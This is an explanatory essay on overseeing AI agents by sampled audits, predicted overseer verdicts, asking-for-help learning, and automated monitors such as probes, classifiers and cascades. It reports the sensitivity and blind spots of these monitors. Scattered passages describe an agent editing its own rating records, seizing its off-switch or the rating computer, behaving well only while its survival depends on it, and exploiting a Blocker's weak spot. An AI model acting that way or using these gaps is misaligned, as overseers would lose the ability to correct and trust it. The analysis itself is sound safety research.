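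The inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on whether earlier violations went undetected, which the inspector usually cannot know. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. In a series of thefts of nuclear material, for example, the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. An overseer facing a harmful plan made of many small steps would likewise need a penalty that grew with the value of the next step, but penalties on a fixed rating scale eventually reach a maximum.

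In these games, if there are fewer inspections than periods, the inspectee sometimes violates even against the best inspection plan. The outcome changes if the inspector can announce the plan and be held to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues describe as leadership in the 1995 version of their survey. Von Stengel shows that the inspectee then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, although the inspection probabilities are the same as before. At those probabilities, violating is no better than waiting, and inspecting slightly more often would make it strictly worse. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the inspectee can verify, to decide when to inspect. For an agent service, the equivalent would be a published audit rate and a selection procedure that the operator cannot quietly skip on busy days.

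Auditors also have to detect some violations within a certain time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest an inspector can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For an agent that publishes private records, the critical time is practically zero, so a later review helps only if the expectation of a penalty deters the agent.

### Evidence from tax audits

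The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that inspections cause it, since most people might have complied anyway. Researchers have to vary audits at random to measure their effect.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned half of a group of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to a thorough audit and used the other half for comparison. In the working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues (2010) report that people who had been audited later declared substantially more self-reported income. The researchers infer that being audited made people think detection was more likely.

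The experiment also included letters that threatened an audit. People who received them declared more income, and the increase was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. This is good evidence for the basic theory, because people responded to the probability before any new audit took place. It also supports announcing the audit rate in advance.

The results fit a model of rational tax evasion only if the model separates self-reported income from income that third parties, such as employers, report. When a third party reports income, the tax office can compare that figure with the taxpayer's on every return without a full audit. The threat of a random audit matters for income that only the taxpayer reports.

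This evidence is a limited guide to AI systems. Tax evasion is common enough for researchers to measure, and the stakes are low because one person's evasion does little damage. An increase in declared income shows that more people complied, or that people complied more fully, but not that audits can reduce the violation rate to one in a million. Taxpayers also understand what an audit is and have a lasting interest in their own money. The main uncertainty in applying the theory to a trained AI system is whether it has anything comparable.

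### Would a trained system avoid what the overseer would condemn?

Christiano has argued that a capable system trained to earn high ratings would avoid disastrous actions, even though the overseer reviews only some of its decisions. Such an action would get a terrible rating if reviewed, so a system that chooses actions by their expected rating would take it only if the likely benefit in all the other cases made up for that risk.

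He adds that the system can usually act cautiously instead and, if the overseer reviews the case, explain what might have gone wrong. Suppose an agent could finish a job an hour sooner by skipping the backup. If it makes the backup and explains that the job might have destroyed the customer's records, a sensible overseer will not mark it down for the lost hour, so the agent has no reason to take the risk.

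If a system takes the reckless action anyway, Christiano reasons, one of four things must have gone wrong:

- The overseer would not have recognised the disaster during a review.
- The cautious course really was worse, even in the overseer's considered judgement.
- The overseer would not have accepted a sound explanation for the caution.
- The argument itself is mistaken, or the system did not recognise it.

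He thought the second was unlikely unless the disaster was minor, and that the first and third would cause trouble for the scheme in plainer ways, so people should study them anyway. He also noted that the overseer only needs to generally prefer cautious plans to aggressive ones after hearing the reasons, and does not need to recognise every disastrous plan.

If 1% of cases are audited, the penalty from a terrible rating must be more than 100 times the gain from recklessness to deter it. That is plausible when the reckless action saves an hour and the scale allows very low ratings, but much harder when the gain is large.

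The hardest case is an action that removes the overseer's power to penalise. Suppose an agent finds a way to change the records that hold its own ratings. The penalty applies if the audit comes before the change, but afterwards the agent can give itself any rating it likes. The penalty is then zero, so no audit rate can make it outweigh the gain. Failed attempts could still earn a bad rating, but that threat weakens as success becomes more likely.

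Christiano considered a similar case in which a malicious answer takes over the computer that assigns the ratings. He argued that a slightly less capable system would probably notice the weakness before any system could exploit it, and could help people repair it. This is a reasonable hope if systems improve in small steps and the earlier ones cooperate. The protection then comes from finding the weakness in advance, since audits deter nothing once the takeover has succeeded.

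The essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* disputes the same kind of reasoning in the work of Kosoy, who studies mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Kosoy's reasoning is that, in a well-designed setup, a system that seized control of its own off-switch would score poorly, so a regret bound proving that the system will score well also proves that it will leave the switch alone. The essay questions whether such indirect arguments work and favors tackling the seizure of the switch directly. The figures for ρ partly support this doubt, because when a single action can lose everything, a regret bound of the kind Christiano uses still allows that action.

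Deterrence also requires the system to care about its ratings in the situation it faces. Training keeps whatever tendencies led to good ratings, and a concern for ratings is only one of them. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines a training process that produces a system with something like an instinct for survival. The system performs well while its survival depends on doing so, but may behave quite differently once it has another way to survive. He calls the scenario outlandish and argues that further training would select against every departure from the intended behaviour, so the intended behaviour would win in the end. That argument holds only if people can still continue training the system after a departure.

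Even a system that cares about its ratings must predict them to be deterred. If it learns only from its own past ratings, it has no reason to avoid an action that no overseer has yet condemned. It would keep taking that action until an audit included it, so audits would only correct the behavior after the fact. To avoid the first harmful action, the system has to infer how the overseer would judge it, either from less serious cases or from a general understanding of people. Christiano's other Arbital post acknowledges that a system that acts on predicted verdicts can err by predicting them wrongly. Developers can supply some of the missing cases by staging disasters before deployment and rating the system's response.

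Penalties have no effect on harm that the system does not expect. If the agent mistakes a customer's live database for a test copy, it will expect a good rating for deleting the database, regardless of the audit rate or the severity of the penalty.

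## Predicting what the overseer would say

At a 1% audit rate, the overseer never sees 990,000 of the example service's million daily actions. Christiano proposed predicting the overseer's verdict on them.

### A coin that almost always comes up tails

In his Arbital post on the human in the counterfactual loop, Christiano describes a system that handles each decision as follows.

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
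2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the case to a human with the relevant context. The answer may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, it predicts what the human would say if asked.
4. It acts on the prediction.

The human's answer gives the predictor a real event to predict and later serves as training data. It never decides the case at hand, even when the coin comes up heads. Because the predictor cannot predict the coin flip, it has to predict in every case what the human will say if consulted.

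With a 0.001% chance of heads, the example service would send the overseer ten cases a day instead of 10,000. Ten people could then each spend a full working day on one case.

Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the chance of consulting the human to zero. First, a human who steps in once a century may forget what the job is, though one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data. A sophisticated system can get much of it indirectly, just as someone who hears a person ask for care with some boxes can guess that the person wouldn't want them dropped. A weaker system may have to consult the human regularly, but many similar systems could share the answers.

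### What strong and weak predictors deliver

A strong predictor models people well enough to make few errors. Christiano thinks a system with such a predictor could do better than one with a real human in the loop, because it can instantly predict what a human would decide after hours of thought. It can also account for objections that nobody wrote down. For example, a rule to buy any asset whose price will rise tomorrow goes wrong if a court is about to freeze the asset. A good predictor would predict that the human would object, so the system wouldn't buy it.

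A weak predictor makes errors that a human overseer would catch. Christiano defends it by arguing that these errors don't come from the system having different goals from the overseer. This matters for how the system behaves as its predictions improve, but an agent that mispredicts what the overseer would say can still delete a customer's records.

Even a weak predictor may do better than a human who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Christiano suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, obtaining verdicts after long deliberation, and seeing whether the AI or a human predicts those verdicts better. At the example service, the test could compare the predictor with reviewers who have six seconds per action, using the ten-minute verdict as the standard. If the predictor did better, the case for keeping the hurried reviewers would be much weaker, at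 least for ordinary actions.

None of this stops a system that is trying to bypass the human. Christiano grants that every form of oversight depends on the system lacking either the motive or the means to do so. The predictor adds another component that can fail, but he considers this a minor addition because there are already many.

### The dispute over when such a system fails

Christiano debated the scheme on Arbital with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety. They called a system that carries out human orders a "genie". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to systems whose orders are limited in scope. A "pseudo-genie" carries out the orders it predicts a human would give.

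Christiano claimed that a pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed too. He also made the stronger claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to seem obviously and badly wrong. If the stronger claim is true, developers only need to eliminate gross prediction errors, not small ones.

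Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim with conditions. A human whom the system consults once in a hundred questions has no memory of the previous 99, and so may answer differently from one who answered them all. The overseer of the example service might approve a change to an agent's permissions without knowing that it was the fortieth that week. Yudkowsky also doubted that most genies worth building could predict people reliably at the most critical moments, and he expected most attempts to turn a genie into a pseudo-genie to fail for that reason.

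His main objection to the stronger claim is that an error can be obvious to a human and still be reasonable given the data. He imagines ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts that the human will say "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake is obvious to the human, but nothing the AI had observed suggested that the balls would be white.

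Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a human would raise an important objection in about one round out of a hundred. On any single round, the most likely prediction is that the human will not raise it. A system that always acts on the most likely prediction is right 99% of the time but never predicts the objection, even over a million rounds in which a human would have raised it about 10,000 times. He expected Christiano to answer that after 99 rounds without the objection it becomes very likely, so leaving it out of the hundredth would be a large error. But there may be a gradual decline with no final round.

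A system could reduce this problem by sampling its predictions, so that an objection with a 1% chance appears in about 1% of rounds. The system would still have to estimate that chance correctly, which is hard for an objection it has rarely or never seen.

Christiano described his aim as narrow. He argued that, given an AI that works well with human involvement, one can build an AI that works well with minimal involvement, provided it predicts humans well enough. He compared this to one step out of ten in his wider approach. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, as long as "well enough" meant that the predictions were accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He attributed the remaining disagreement to his view that building a safe AI is like building a space shuttle, where one faulty seal can destroy everything. Christiano replied that their practical differences probably came more from different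 approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

Yudkowsky's condition is hard for sampled oversight to meet. More audits make a prediction more reasonable given past data, but a predictor that has learned everything it can from the first nine barrels can still be wrong about the tenth.

### Why 99.99% accuracy is not enough

Suppose the example service's predictor agrees with the overseer on 99.99% of actions, so it is wrong about 100 actions a day. At that accuracy, how often it misses the day's one seriously harmful action depends on which actions it gets wrong. If the errors fell at random, it would miss the harmful action about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. If they fell on the 100 least familiar actions and the harmful action was usually one of those, the predictor would miss it almost every day.

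There is good reason to expect the less favourable pattern, because predictors learn most from common cases and the audit at the example service includes a harmful action only once every 100 days on average. A predictor that approved everything would be right about serious harm 99.9999% of the time.

The operator can check average accuracy quickly, because a day's 10,000 audits contain about one error at this level. Checking how well the predictor recognises harmful actions takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that it recognises at least 99% of them, the overseer would need 299 audited harmful actions, all predicted correctly. At one every 100 days, that would take about 82 years. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, makes the same point about training and suggests a form of adversarial training that draws extra cases from a guess about where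 the risks lie.

### Predictors that know when to ask

If a predictor can recognise the cases where it might be wrong, it can send those to the overseer and answer the rest itself.

Li, Littman and Walsh formalized this idea in 2008 as "knows what it knows" learning. The learner must either predict accurately or say that it does not know, and there is a limit on how often it may say so. In the simplest case, the learner knows that one rule on a list is correct. It predicts only when every rule that fits the answers so far gives the same prediction, and otherwise asks for the answer.

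Suppose the overseer judges deletions by one of 20 possible rules. An agent that asks whenever the remaining rules disagree never makes a wrong prediction, and it asks at most 19 questions because each answer rules out at least one rule. An agent that instead follows the majority of the remaining rules, and learns the right answer after each decision, makes at most four mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. With a million possible rules, the first agent may need 999,999 questions, while the second makes at most 19 mistakes. Avoiding every mistake can therefore take far more of the overseer's time than keeping the number of mistakes small.

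The cautious method also fails if the true rule is not on the list. Nobody can list every rule an overseer might apply to an agent that writes code and moves money, so a practical system needs another way to tell that its evidence is inconclusive. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues called this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is a system that detects when its training data fit several interpretations that give different answers in the present case, and then asks which one is meant.

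Suppose every deletion that the overseer has approved involved an old file in a test account. The agent could infer that old files are safe to delete, or that anything in a test account is. When a request arrives to delete an old file belonging to a real customer, only the first inference supports deleting it, so the agent should ask. Arbital lists the chance to query the user as one advantage of a system that works on limited tasks, but adds that someone or something must first identify the situation as ambiguous.

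*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies this caution in a learner that may decline to answer while an adversary mixes corrupted cases in with ordinary ones. The learner does not know in advance what ordinary cases look like. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force it to make at least on the order of *T*^α wrong predictions or *T*^(1−α) needless abstentions over *T* cases. Ignoring constants, with a million cases and α = 1/4, that means about 32 wrong predictions or about 32,000 needless abstentions.

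It is best to ask the overseer about borderline cases. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) analyses a safe classification problem in which the cases that need testing to guarantee safety are those near the boundary between the two classes.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often an agent has to ask for help if a single mistake may be irreparable, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or consults a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is how far this chance falls below the mentor's.

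This goal is stricter than the low average loss in Christiano's low-stakes setting. If each of *T* actions had a 1/√*T* chance of causing a catastrophe, the average chance would approach zero as *T* grew. But over a million actions, each would carry a risk of one in a thousand, and the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero. They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, with the share of steps on which it asks for help approaching zero.

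The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor. To apply the mentor's answers to new cases, it needs the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This is called local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's action from one input to another a distance *D* away, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most *L* × *D*, where *L* is a constant. With *L* = 2 and a distance of 0.01, it falls by at most 2 percentage points.

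Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. To prove this, they divide the range of inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action separately in each, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

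With a million actions, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. In this construction, each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, because the sections are narrow and local generalization limits the damage. But the risks accumulate, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

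The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that policies in the class can decide in every possible combination. The class of policies that approve payments up to some limit has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy approves a payment of $600 and refuses one of $500. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated on particular points. They require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, if an adversary can choose every input exactly. Even the payment-limit class does not meet this condition if amounts can take any value in a continuous range.

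The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, consults the mentor at random moments and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits the number of wrong actions. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar case, and asks the mentor if not, which limits the damage any wrong action can do. With both limits, total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows.

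*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same position and acts independently from there. Some earlier definitions of regret measure only how well an agent does in the situation it has reached, so an agent that destroyed a database and then did as well as it could without it would count as successful. Under the stricter comparison, the agent's average reward per step still approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help still falls to zero.

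The rate of questions falls very slowly when inputs are complex. If *n* numbers describe each input, the number of questions over *T* steps grows at most in proportion to *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) in the 2024 theorem and *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) in the 2025 one. The limits below are for a million steps and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing each input (*n*) | Questions, 2024 theorem | Questions, 2025 theorem |
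|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

Under the 2025 theorem, an agent whose input is a single number would need 100 million actions, or 100 days at the example service, to bring its rate of asking down to 1%. With ten numbers, it would need 10⁴⁴ actions. These are upper limits for the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to help, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of input.

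*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where an agent has nobody to ask but can choose to do nothing. Doing nothing always earns zero, while acting can earn at most 1 unit but lose any amount. When the agent does nothing, it doesn't learn what acting would have earned. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, and it is sensible never to act. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution and some are familiar, a cautious agent can learn where acting is safe, though its guarantee also weakens rapidly as inputs become more complex.

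The model works only if doing nothing is safe. An agent usually does no harm by not starting to move a customer's database, but if it stops halfway, it may leave the customer with two incomplete copies.

### A human overseer and an imitator in Atari games

In an early practical test of these ideas, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. For about four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each action that would have caused a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

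Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each of three games. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They set the Blocker's threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant that it also blocked some harmless actions.

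Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in control, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker initially prevented this, but the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The Blocker had probably seen too few similar positions, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

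The failure illustrates the problem with average accuracy. While seeking points, the agent found a position where the Blocker was wrong and kept returning to it, so a case that was rare in the training data became common in use.

The Pong Blocker was more robust. It stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to an agent previously rewarded for causing them. Evans reports in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a presentation based on a draft of the study, that the Blocker correctly blocked downward moves inside the forbidden zone even though its training data contained no positions there. However, the forbidden zone in Pong is simple because a lower paddle is worse, whereas deaths in Road Runner happen in more varied ways.

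The study also tested whether penalties alone would deter agents, by penalizing some for each catastrophe without blocking their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything an agent could gain in a game, yet the agents did not stop causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, this was because further training after a long period without catastrophes made the agents forget what they had learned, and they had to cause another to relearn it. A penalty that outweighs any possible gain therefore may not deter a system that is still learning, even when every violation is penalized.

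Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time by multiplying the time per label, the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of labelled catastrophes needed. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. Examples were plentiful because the agent kept attempting catastrophes early on. If it had attempted one only every 100,000 frames, the labelling would have taken 110 days.

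By the same formula, if one action in a million is harmful, the overseer of the example service would need to review 120 million actions to collect 120 harmful examples. At 10,000 ten-minute reviews a day, that would take about 33 years. This assumes that harmful actions are no harder to learn to recognize than the forbidden zone in Pong.

Later work has mostly used human intervention to help robots learn faster. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several such methods. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel or risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the human's correction doesn't have to be good. HIL-SERL stores the corrections for further training. In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot and choose when to step in. *UniIntervene++* hands both the timing and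 the correction to a second learning agent, but keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### What the guarantees require

Every method that asks for help depends on dangerous cases either looking unfamiliar or resembling cases the overseer has already ruled on. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the case would have to treat the two spots as different.

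Agents that work with computers often face such jumps. The commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single word, so an agent that measured similarity by wording would treat them as almost the same case and apply the overseer's approval of one to the other without asking. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Yudkowsky's tenth barrel is an even harder case because the AI cannot see any difference between it and the other nine.

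The agent also needs time to ask. In the asking-for-help theorems, the mentor answers before the agent acts, whereas Christiano's human may answer long afterwards. If the example service's agent asked about 1% of its actions, the 208 reviewers could handle the questions, but each of those actions would wait at least ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments a system could block a suspicious action and let a human evaluate it later. This comes too late if the danger began earlier, as in Evans's example of blocking the last action before a truck speeding on a slippery road crashes. He suggests that the human could block actions well before they become dangerous.

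Finally, the overseer has to be right. The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that perfectly copies a dangerous mentor has zero regret. If each of the mentor's actions had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million actions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one, and the agent's actions would carry the same risk. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

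## Cheap automated checks on every action

An agent that asks for help has to notice that a case is dangerous or unfamiliar. An automated check that takes little compute can run on every action, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing, but it is less accurate on each action than the overseer would be.

### Ninety per cent sensitivity, 1% false alarms

Suppose the example service runs a check with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless actions. Each day, the check would flag about 10,000 harmless actions and have a 90% chance of flagging the one seriously harmful action.

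The same 208 people who carried out the 1% random audit can review all these flags instead, which raises a harmful action's chance of reaching a reviewer from 1% to 90%. The check can also run before an action takes effect, so the service could hold the 10,000 flagged actions until a reviewer clears them and let the other 990,000 proceed immediately. Seriously harmful actions would then go through about once every ten days instead of once a day.

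The reviewers would find the work monotonous, because only about one flag in 11,000 is real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones a million to one, so flagging even 1% of them by mistake produces far more false flags than real ones. A person who reviews 48 cases a day would see a real one about once in 231 shifts and could easily start approving cases by reflex. The share of real flags depends heavily on how common harmful actions are.

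| Harm rate *p* | Harmful actions flagged per day | Harmless actions flagged per day | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 11,112 |

The false-alarm rate in the last row would have to fall from 1% to about one in a million for half the flags to be real.

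Still, a flagged action is 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. This factor is the likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. It is convenient for comparing checks because it measures how much more harm reviewers find per hour when they look at flagged actions instead of random ones.

A check also makes clean results more informative. After one day of random audits without a harmful action, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate was 300 in a million. One day without a harmful action among the flagged actions lowers it to about 3.3 in a million, and four such days bring it below one in a million. But this calculation assumes 90% sensitivity, and the operator needs harmful examples to establish that figure. Catching 29 out of 29 harmful actions is just enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that a check's sensitivity is at least 90%. The example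 service produces about 29 harmful actions in a month, but nobody knows which they are, so developers usually test checks on staged or synthetic cases.

### What a check can read

Christiano suggested one kind of check in Arbital's *Efficient feedback* to reduce the number of human ratings needed. Developers train a second system, an evaluator, to predict the rating a person would give, and use it to train the first system in parallel. The evaluator needs new human ratings throughout, because the first system's answers change as it improves, and old ratings are little help in predicting how a person would rate the new answers. Christiano saw an advantage in having the evaluator compare several answers instead of scoring each one, because scores need constant adjustment as standards rise, while comparisons stay valid.

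Classifiers can check a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained one classifier to screen users' requests and another to screen the model's answers, using synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A developer can generate as many synthetic examples as it likes, so the shortage of real harmful cases does not hold up training. But the classifiers learn the harms on the list and may miss others.

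That first system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, since an answer can look innocent on its own. Hired attackers found the new version harder to defeat, but it used 50% more computation.

A probe reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word. Many probes are just a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen so that harmful cases score high. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text, compared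 with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from its developer don't have.

The fourth kind is a language model that reads the record of what an agent has done. Claude Code's automatic approval mode works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments, so that they cannot sway the checker toward approval, and the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. When its engineers included this material, the checker performed worse on their test set. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

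Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI still monitors this reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

### Cascades

Operators can combine a check that uses very little compute with a fairly good one that uses more, in a cascade. The first check examines every action and passes suspicious ones to the second, which may pass any that still look suspicious to a person. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads only to a second automated check.

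Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade in which a small language model screened traffic and sent about 10% of it to a model three times its size. Together with other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier. The small model accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on everything. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's compute by a further factor of about eight.

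In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation. At the same rates, the example service would have 55,000 escalated actions and 500 final flags a day. About ten people could review those flags.

The system takes a weighted average of the probe's score and the second stage's score, with slightly more weight on the probe. This works because the two stages make partly different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other.

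If the second stage can clear a case outright, it can lower the cascade's sensitivity but not raise it. In Claude Code's check, for example, the first stage answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it decides to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%.

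At the example service, that second stage would cut the number of flags from about 85,000 a day to 4,000. Reviewing 85,000 a day would take about 1,770 people, so the second stage is probably worth adding, even though it more than doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

Anthropic also avoids sending most flags to a person. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the job. A person is called in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore typically leads to one retry rather than taking ten minutes of an overseer's time, but the flagged action doesn't get a careful review.

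Another design passes cases to a second stage when the first is unsure. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ranked cases by their probe score and passed those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model. This typically matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a third to a half of the compute, or exceeded it with the same compute. The rule suited their test data because half the cases were high-stakes, which put the doubtful ones near the middle. If one action in a million were harmful, the middle of the ranking would consist almost entirely of ordinary actions, and the operator would have to pass on the highest-scoring actions instead.

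### Measured performance

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, such as those about medical or financial decisions. They trained the probes on one layer of a large open model, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on other collections of mostly human-written text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests to help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from legitimate security work. The table shows both papers' results alongside those for Claude Code.

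| Check | What it reads | Harmful or high-stakes cases caught | Other cases flagged | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, McKenzie and colleagues | Activations | 43% | 1% | About a millionth of a language model's |
| Best language model, McKenzie and colleagues | Conversation | 55% | 1% | One model run per case |
| Selected probe, Kramár and colleagues | Activations | 91% of short attack requests | 0.7% of ordinary short requests | Under 1/10,000 of a language model's |
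| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues | Request | 91% of short attack requests | 0.3% of ordinary short requests | One model run per case |
| Claude Code, first stage, Anthropic | User's messages and tool calls | 93% | 8.5% | A one-word answer per action |
| Claude Code, both stages, Anthropic | User's messages and tool calls | 83% | 0.4% | Written reasoning on flagged actions as well |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that the 90% and 1% in the running example are achievable for some kinds of harm and optimistic for others. With the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study, the daily harmful action would reach a reviewer 43% of the time, which is poor for a safeguard but still 43 times the rate of a random audit of the same size. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models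 could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

Checks seem to work best when they look for a narrow range of harms. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, their best probe let attackers succeed in about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attempts. The category "seriously harmful" is much broader, and an operator that runs a separate check for each kind of harm has to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

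Kramár and colleagues also found that a cascade combining a probe with a language model could outperform either one alone. When a probe passed its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped for most of the combinations they tried.

Many studies report a single figure, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can be badly misleading about rare events. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is high, at 0.92, but an operator who can tolerate only 5% false alarms has to set the threshold so high that the check catches no harmful cases.

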